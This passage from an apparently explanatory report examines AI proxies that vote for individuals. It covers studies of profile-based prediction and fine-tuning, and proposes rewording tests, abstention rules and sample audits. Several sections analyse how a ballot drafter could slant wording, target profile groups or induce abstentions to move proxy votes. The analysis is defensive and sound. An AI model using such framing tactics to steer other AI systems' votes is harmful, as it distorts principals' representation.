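*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides more formal evidence on instructions. Its agents interview people and then negotiate for them, in this case over how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In 5,947 simulated discussions on behalf of invented people, the final budget was closer to a person's preferred one when their agent was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Exaggerated numbers worked less well than plain ones, and arguing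 more analytically made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those on the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

Most of these effects would not carry over to voting, because a ballot counts each vote once, regardless of how long the proxy's reasoning is or how firmly it keeps to a position. Stating preferences as numbers might still help, because a specific limit on a fee is harder to reinterpret than a general dislike of fees.

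Anthis and colleagues also tested the process with 746 Americans. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they spoke for themselves in a discussion with agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system wrote the budget after interviewing them. They generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. However, each person saw only one version of each discussion, so they could not have known whether different wording would have changed their agent's position. Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

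### Hundreds of past answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested far more detailed profiles in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between predicted and actual answers, with distance expressed as a fraction of the answer scale.

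| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers | Differences between people explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.1% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.2% |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 | 4.4% |

The last column shows how much of the variation around each question's average answer the predictions explained. It comes from a reanalysis in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), which used slightly different settings.

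Random answers would have scored 0.629 for accuracy, so the model achieved most of its improvement over random without any information about the person. The full record helped the model tell people apart but hardly brought its predictions closer to their answers.

Ahn and colleagues show why accuracy is a poor measure of customisation. For the same participants, guessing other people's average answer to each question scored 76.9 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 with the full record scored 75.8. A proxy could therefore do well on this measure while casting the same vote for every principal. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality tests, where models often stayed close to what people in general would answer.

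*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a German household panel, with a best accuracy of 0.788 and a correlation roughly three times as high as in the American data. The comparison is loose because the questions differed from those in the American studies. In every model tested, providing a person's past answers as a conversation worked better than providing a written summary, so a proxy provider should probably keep a voter's actual answers and not only a description of them.

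### Training a model on people's choices

A developer can fine-tune a model, training it further on examples of people's choices, instead of adding information to the prompt. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports a test with 267 Brazilians, who chose between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. Six models from 2023 and 2024 were trained on the choices of half the participants. They then predicted about 70 to 77 percent of the other half's choices correctly, given only those people's demographics and politics.

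Each of the thesis's "digital twins" was a single model used for every participant in the test, and it had been given none of their choices. Each model had one inference rule, which the researchers had improved for everybody at once. The models did learn more than party loyalty. When left-wing participants preferred a proposal from Lula's programme to one from outside it, the models predicted this at least 80 percent of the time. A rule that assumed people always support their own side's candidate was right 71 percent of the time.

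The Brazilian experiment also provides the closest evidence on whether customisation reduces sensitivity to presentation. Before fine-tuning, the models always chose whichever proposal came first, an extreme case of a common component. Training them on each pair in both orders made their choices depend on the proposals too, but some models still chose the same proposal in both orders less than 70 percent of the time. A developer could likewise train proxies on several wordings of the same measure, though nobody seems to have tested this with voter profiles.

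Fine-tuning can also produce variety without making the votes more faithful. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with the originals. Fine-tuning raised the first model's typical spread of predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. In the toy model, that would reduce the effect of a small push by about a third when the proxies are evenly divided. But the share of variation that the first model explained by predicting people's particular views on each question fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent, and the second model's share fell from 5.7 to 0.5 percent. The first model's average answers also moved further from the human averages, from 8.6 to 20.3 points away on a 100-point scale. An error of that size could distort a ballot result more than most slanted titles.

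None of these studies trained a separate model for each person. Doing so would require many choices from every voter, and all the models would still start from the same original model.

### When the profile is silent

Ahn and colleagues' analysis also helps explain why extra information achieves so little on new questions. They treat person $p$'s answer to question $i$ as a sum of four parts:

$$y_{pi} = \mu_i + a_p + g_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

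Here $\mu_i$ is the average answer to the question, $a_p$ is the person's general tendency to give high or low answers, and $g_{pi}$ is their stable view on this question. $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is noise that changes when the same person answers again.

More than 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answers, 55 percent came from $g_{pi}$, 6 percent from $a_p$ and the rest from noise. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the variation in $g_{pi}$, while GPT-4.1-mini, given their answers to other questions, recovered about 10 percent. A proxy voting on something its principal never addressed must likewise predict the principal's view from what it knows of their views on other questions.

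The model recovered about a quarter of the variation in $g_{pi}$ on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1 percent on 29 other questions, even though people's views on those were almost as stable. Policy questions are closer to ballot measures, so the first figure is more relevant, and it may be high enough to protect some votes on taxes. For a groundwater measure, the share recovered could be anywhere between the two figures.

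When a proxy recovers little of $g_{pi}$, its vote depends mainly on the model's estimate of $\mu_i$, which is the same for every voter. A ballot title that changes this estimate will therefore move all such proxies together. Peng and colleagues found a similar dependence on the model default. When the model had each person's full record, its answers differed by an average of 0.175 of the scale from those it gave without a profile, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. Its answers were also more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges than those people's were, so hundreds of personal answers had not removed the lean shared across its predictions.

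Part of the problem is that models underuse the information they have. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the same records, together with other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It explained 15.4 percent of the variation around the average answers, compared with 5.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. A proxy provider could do the same by asking a few thousand of its users how they would vote on the groundwater measure and using their answers to estimate everyone else's votes. This would replace the model's default with recent human opinion, but the provider would have to ask the question fairly.

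Asking the voter directly is better still, if they have a view. The Stanford students often found that they had none. Sometimes Claude suggested a principle that seemed right once they read it, and sometimes they felt it was doing their thinking for them. If one model interviews millions of voters, its choice of questions could move their stated views in the same direction before any drafter gets involved, and the profiles would then contain a common component of their own.

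### Who has the thinnest profile

Customisation works better for some people than for others. In the Brazilian experiment, all six models predicted choices more accurately for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for college-educated participants than for others. Peng and colleagues also found higher accuracy for people with more education, and for those with higher incomes, but in their study accuracy was higher for political moderates. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) built profiles from years of Dutch survey answers and found that they worked worst for people with unusual patterns of answers and for subjective questions.

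If the model represents some political groups less accurately than others, ballot wording could affect those groups more. For example, if it represents conservatives less accurately than liberals, more of conservatives' votes may depend on the model's default, and a slanted title would move more of their votes than liberals'. The drafter might not intend this or even know about it.

The effort of fitting a proxy adds to the inequality. Many people would use a proxy because they have no time to study the ballot, and they are unlikely to first spend two and a half hours answering questions. A provider could fill in their profiles from emails, purchases or browsing history, but this would require far more private information than most people want to connect to their votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns that governments or others could use such detailed political profiles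 to monitor and manipulate citizens. It recommends that people control their own data and models, and that systems collect as little data as possible.

Collecting less information may leave more profiles with nothing relevant to a given measure. The thesis argues that limited demographic information can be enough to estimate what a whole population wants, but a proxy has to represent one person. Some reduction may lose little, since Peng and colleagues got very similar results from a summary one tenth as long as the full record. Shorter profiles would also limit the damage from a leak, because a drafter with leaked profiles could test titles on the real electorate instead of an invented one.

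### Wording aimed at one group

Individual reactions cancel only if they are unrelated, and voters with similar profiles will often react alike. If group $g$ contains a fraction $w_g$ of a model's voters and a title changes its yes share by $C_g$, the total changes by

$$C = \sum_g w_g C_g$$

Suppose a provider offers ready-made profiles, and 30 percent of its users choose one called "low taxes". A title that describes the well fee as "paid by users, not taxpayers" raises the yes share in this group by 10 points and lowers it by 1 point among everyone else, so the overall yes share rises by 2.3 points. The drafter can find such a title using only the profile's text, which the provider would probably publish.

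Shareholder advice is also becoming more customised. Glass Lewis (2025) plans to replace its single benchmark policy and help all of its clients vote according to their own policies. Gunderson Dettmer reports that Glass Lewis checked its four new perspectives against the voting records of more than 2,000 funds. Two of the perspectives treat human-rights proposals as financially immaterial unless there is demonstrable harm, while another generally supports well-crafted proposals at companies with material exposure to the problem. Different clients could therefore receive different recommendations on the Microsoft human-rights proposal that Hall gave his delegate.

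Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Shifts To Multi-Perspective Research Model* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, suggests that companies work out which perspectives their key shareholders are likely to adopt and tailor their disclosures to those perspectives. This is legitimate communication with investors, but a drafter could tailor ballot wording to groups of voters in the same way.

The change may also have little effect on votes about executive pay and directors. The pay consultancy Meridian expects this mainly because clients already use the research to apply their own policies. In Meridian's *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026), the large differences between the four reports are on environmental and social issues. Where the perspectives agree, a company's argument that succeeds under one will probably succeed under all four.

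A fund that writes its own policy also has staff who can decide in advance how to vote on hundreds of kinds of proposal, which few individual voters could do. The first full season of votes under Glass Lewis's new system will be in 2028.

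## Checking votes against rewordings, abstaining and auditing the count

Even if every proxy runs on the same model and half of the profiles contain nothing about groundwater, two checks are possible without a second model or fuller profiles. Before voting, a proxy can check whether its vote changes when the ballot is reworded. An election authority can compare the proxies' total with what a sample of principals say they want.

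### The rewording test

A proxy could run the first check in four steps:

1. Obtain several versions of the measure with the same legal effect. One uses the sponsors' terms, one the opponents' terms, and the others plain language.
2. Infer a vote from each version in a fresh session, using the same profile each time.
3. Cast the vote if all the versions give the same answer.
4. If they don't, ask the principal, and abstain if no reply comes.

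The Californian's proxy would probably vote the same way on every version of a tax measure. On the well fee, it might vote yes when the title mentions drinking water and no when the title mentions a new fee. If so, it would ask her how to vote.

Similar rules exist for factual questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a system that rephrases a query, compares the answers and abstains if a score exceeds 0.55:

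$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

$A$ is the agreement among three answers to the same query, $P$ is the similarity between the answers to the original and the rephrased query, and $C$ is the fraction of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. A voting proxy shouldn't average the three in this way. If $A$ and $C$ are both 1, the score is only 0.33 even when rephrasing changes the answer completely, so the system would still answer. A proxy should abstain whenever its answers to the original and reworded question disagree.

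Requiring every version to agree will also block some votes needlessly, because a model's answers vary even when the wording stays the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, found that repeated answers to the same request for advice disagreed 7 percent of the time. If every proxy were that inconsistent, about 17 percent would fail a five-version test by chance. The real figure should be lower, since the inconsistency is probably concentrated in close cases.

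In the earlier example with 240,000 proxies, half had informative profiles and half had silent ones. If one wording pushes each lean by 0.1 towards yes and another pushes it by 0.1 towards no, about 47,000 proxies will give conflicting answers. About 37,000 of these have silent profiles, so most of the votes the test stops are the ones a drafter could change most easily.

### Who writes the versions

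The easiest way to get the reworded versions is to have the proxy's own model write them, but it may carry the original's slant into each one. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, used a model to slant 60 news articles without changing their facts, by adding loaded words, changing who appeared as the main actor, or reordering the information. Three other models then had to identify the slant and write a neutral version. Their rewrites undid only 4 to 7 percent of the recorded edits. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, its rewrites undid only 7.1 percent.

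Some rewrites may have softened the slant in ways this count missed. But if a model's five versions of a ballot title all keep the title's slant, the proxy will vote the same way on each, and the vote the drafter wanted will pass the test. A drafter who expected the test could also slant the title through the order of its information, where the three models undid only 1 to 4 percent of the edits.

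Models may also be poor at writing the opponents' version. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for left-wing, right-wing and centrist news summaries and found that the results drifted towards the centre. A model's case against the well fee would probably be milder than the opponents' own, so their argument in the voter guide is a better source.

Rewordings by the same model can still help. In *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), a model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, writes guidelines for a consistent answer and then revises its first answer. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, this reduced the gap in bias between framings by an average of 92 percent across eight fairly small models. However, the right answer to those questions was always "unknown", so a model could become consistent by declining to choose,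 which for a proxy would mean abstaining. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the gap for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, fell by less than half, from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

Having a different model write the reworded versions may not change much. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) measured political bias with statements reworded by GPT-4, then repeated the test with rewordings by Llama 3.1, and the results did not change drastically for most of the models tested. This is reassuring for a study of average bias, but it may also mean that the rewordings by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 shared a slant.

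People could write the versions instead. This would take little work, because one set per measure would serve a million proxies. Chandramouli and Gernand compromised for their gambles by having a model outside the test write the paraphrases and one of the researchers read them. Whoever writes a shared set also becomes a drafter, so there is good reason to let each side supply its own version and have officials check both for accuracy.

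A provider could also put both framings into a single text. When Zhang and colleagues stated a 60 percent chance of success together with the 40 percent chance of failure, the share of cases in which gain or loss wording changed the models' advice fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level of ordinary variation between runs. Telling the models to look past the framing lowered the share only to 22.8 percent. Changing the text therefore seems better than warning the model about the framing. But contested terms, unlike probabilities, have no exact complement, so the benefit may be smaller when a proxy reads both groundwater titles together.

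### When few principals reply

Asking the principal works only if she answers. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview people and take part in online deliberations for them. Each week, the site emails users one of their agent's recent actions to review, choosing the one most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users with a submitted opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with theirs, and an email about a past opinion is easier to ignore than a question about a pending vote. Still, people who use a proxy to save time are unlikely to answer a large number of questions.

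The low response might matter less if proxies asked voters only when the proxies lacked information. Habermolt's agents join a deliberation on their own only if they judge that they know enough about the user's views. But the opinions they wrote this way were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, but it suggests that an agent can judge that it knows enough about a person while mostly expressing the model default. Comparing votes across versions is probably a better way to decide when to ask.

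Estonia's online elections give a rough idea of how many voters will take an extra step. According to *I-voting*, from the state information authority (RIA), nearly 10 percent of online voters used an app to check that their vote had reached the server, the highest rate to date. If 10 percent of the 47,000 principals in the groundwater example replied, more than 42,000 votes would remain undecided.

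### Manipulation through abstention

A proxy that abstains when its answers conflict can't cast the wrong vote, but a drafter can still gain from the abstention. Suppose 132,000 of the 240,000 proxies (55 percent) lean no, a lead of 24,000 votes. A new title makes a tenth of these 132,000 unstable, so 13,200 proxies vote yes on that title and no on the other versions. The table assumes that every principal who replies confirms the no vote, and that the proxies of those who don't reply abstain.

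| What the proxy does | No votes lost | Yes votes gained | Change in the margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infers a vote from the ballot title | 13,200 | 13,200 | 26,400 |
| Abstains | 13,200 | 0 | 13,200 |
| Asks, and 10% reply | 11,880 | 0 | 11,880 |
| Asks, and 50% reply | 6,600 | 0 | 6,600 |

If the proxies follow the title, yes wins among them by 2,400 votes. If they abstain, no still wins, but by 10,800 votes instead of 24,000. Abstaining therefore halves the drafter's gain. Asking people how to vote reduces it further, but only to the extent that they reply.

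Wording may also affect abstention much more often than it reverses a vote. Of the 2,153 changes in advice that Zhang and colleagues recorded, only 42 switched between yes and no. Loss wording turned an uncertain answer into a no in 1,301 cases and a yes into an uncertain answer in another 681. If these had been votes, with uncertainty counted as abstention, both changes would have helped the no side.

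Including the opponents' version in the test makes the lost votes less one-sided, because some yes votes become unstable too. But it also gives each side a reason to write a more extreme text than the other. Suppose leans average zero with a spread of 1, the sponsors' version pushes them 0.6 towards yes, and the opponents' version pushes them 0.3 towards no. About a third of the proxies will abstain, and yes will get 58 percent of the votes cast, although the proxies were evenly split. If a measure needs a minimum turnout, its opponents could also defeat it by making enough votes on either side unstable.

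### Auditing a sample

An election authority can look for a shift that the rewording test missed by asking randomly chosen principals how they would vote and comparing their answers with their proxies' votes. If a fraction $a$ of the proxies voted yes for principals who wanted no, and a fraction $b$ did the reverse, the proxies overstated support by $a - b$. With $n$ principals, the standard error of this net difference is

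$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that among 1,000 principals, 125 wanted to vote no but their proxies voted yes, and 75 wanted to vote yes but their proxies voted no. The proxies voted against the wishes of 20 percent of their principals and overstated support by 5 points. The standard error of that shift is 1.4 points, so chance alone would rarely produce one this large. An audit of this size would detect a true 5-point shift about 94 percent of the time, but a 3-point shift only 56 percent of the time.

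An assumption of 20 percent disagreement is reasonable for familiar contests. In *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), language models voted on behalf of real people, based on descriptions of their background and politics. The models matched 84.5 percent of these people's votes on two-way choices from three US national elections. Disagreement would probably be higher on a groundwater fee, partly because people with no settled view give inconsistent answers themselves. At 40 percent disagreement, the standard error would be 2 points, so a 5-point shift would still be noticeable.

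The required sample doesn't grow with the electorate, so an audit costs little more for ten million proxies than for 240,000. If only a tenth of people reply, the authority has to contact 10,000 to hear from 1,000, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. The provider knows how both groups' proxies voted, so comparing those votes can partly check for this.

A gap between proxies and principals doesn't by itself show that the title caused it. To find out, the provider can run the same proxies, with the same profiles and model version, on a neutral text. If $T$ is the proxies' yes share under the ballot title, $N$ their share under the neutral text and $P$ the principals' own share, then

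$$T - P = (T - N) + (N - P)$$

The first difference on the right is the wording effect, and the second is ordinary proxy error. Suppose 54 percent of proxies voted yes and 49 percent of principals wanted to. If 53 percent of proxies vote yes on the neutral text, the wording explains 1 of the 5 points, and the other 4 probably come from a model default that favours fees. If 50 percent vote yes on the neutral text, the wording explains 4 points. The provider can run all 240,000 proxies on the neutral text, so sampling error affects only the estimate of what principals want.

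Principals should answer the neutral text as well, because the slanted title may sway them in the same direction as their proxies and hide part of the shift. Even a large wording effect doesn't prove manipulation, since an official may accidentally write a title that favours one side. But a voter whose proxy cast the wrong vote has the same complaint whether or not the slant was deliberate.

The sample can also help correct the total. The usual method subtracts the average error found in the sample from the proxies' result, so 54 percent yes with a 5-point overstatement becomes 49 percent. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that corrections based on as few as 100 human responses could reduce the bias in simulated survey results to within 5 percent. That is accurate enough to be useful for an opinion poll but not for a close vote. Even with a sample of 1,000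 principals, the corrected yes share could easily be from about 46 to 52 percent. The correction would also replace people's delegated votes with an estimate. An audit before the deadline could instead give the authority grounds to withdraw the title, and one after the vote could support a challenge or a new vote.

### What a counting rule can do

Majumdar and colleagues found that the vote-counting method can also limit the damage from inaccurate AI voters. They used data from a 2023 vote by residents of Aarau, Switzerland, on how to divide a public budget among local projects. The language models predicted individual ballots poorly, with average consistency under 6 percent on the real vote, measured by comparing how each pair of projects ranked. The projects they selected matched the actual winners much better, particularly under the method of equal shares.

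This method splits the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose 1,000 people divide $100,000, so each controls $100. A $60,000 park has 550 supporters, who control only $55,000, so the method doesn't fund it. It does fund a $20,000 library repair with 300 supporters, because they control $30,000. They pay about $67 each and can spend the rest on other projects they support. The usual "greedy" method funds projects in order of popularity while money remains, so it would begin with the park.

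The projects chosen by AI voters and by people were 69.9 percent consistent on average under equal shares and a related proportional method, 31.6 percent higher than under the greedy method. Part of this advantage arose because equal shares tends to select more projects. When the number of winners was the same, the advantage fell to 22.8 percent. Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to keep winning even when some votes change.

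Nobody in this study tried to influence the AI voters through the project descriptions. The consistency figures therefore show that equal shares tolerated errors that were not aimed at a particular project. Equal shares might even help a drafter promote one cheap project, because the drafter would need to win over fewer proxies. Other voters' shares would still limit how much of the budget that project could take.

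The method can't do the same for the groundwater measure, because the measure either passes or fails, with no budget to divide and no second project to give the losing side its share. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Requiring 55 percent for passage would treat the two options unequally. It would make a slanted title less useful to a drafter who wants the measure to pass and more useful to one who wants it to fail.

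Changing how each proxy turns its inference into a vote could help, however. If proxies round their probability of a yes to a whole vote, a title that lowers every proxy's probability from 0.52 to 0.48 turns a unanimous yes into a unanimous no. If each of the 240,000 proxies instead drew its vote at random with the inferred probability, the yes share would fall by only about 4 points. Many principals would object to a lottery, especially those whose views are clear. A provider could use it only for votes that fail the rewording test, instead of abstaining. But a drafter could still gain from a title that makes the model more confident.
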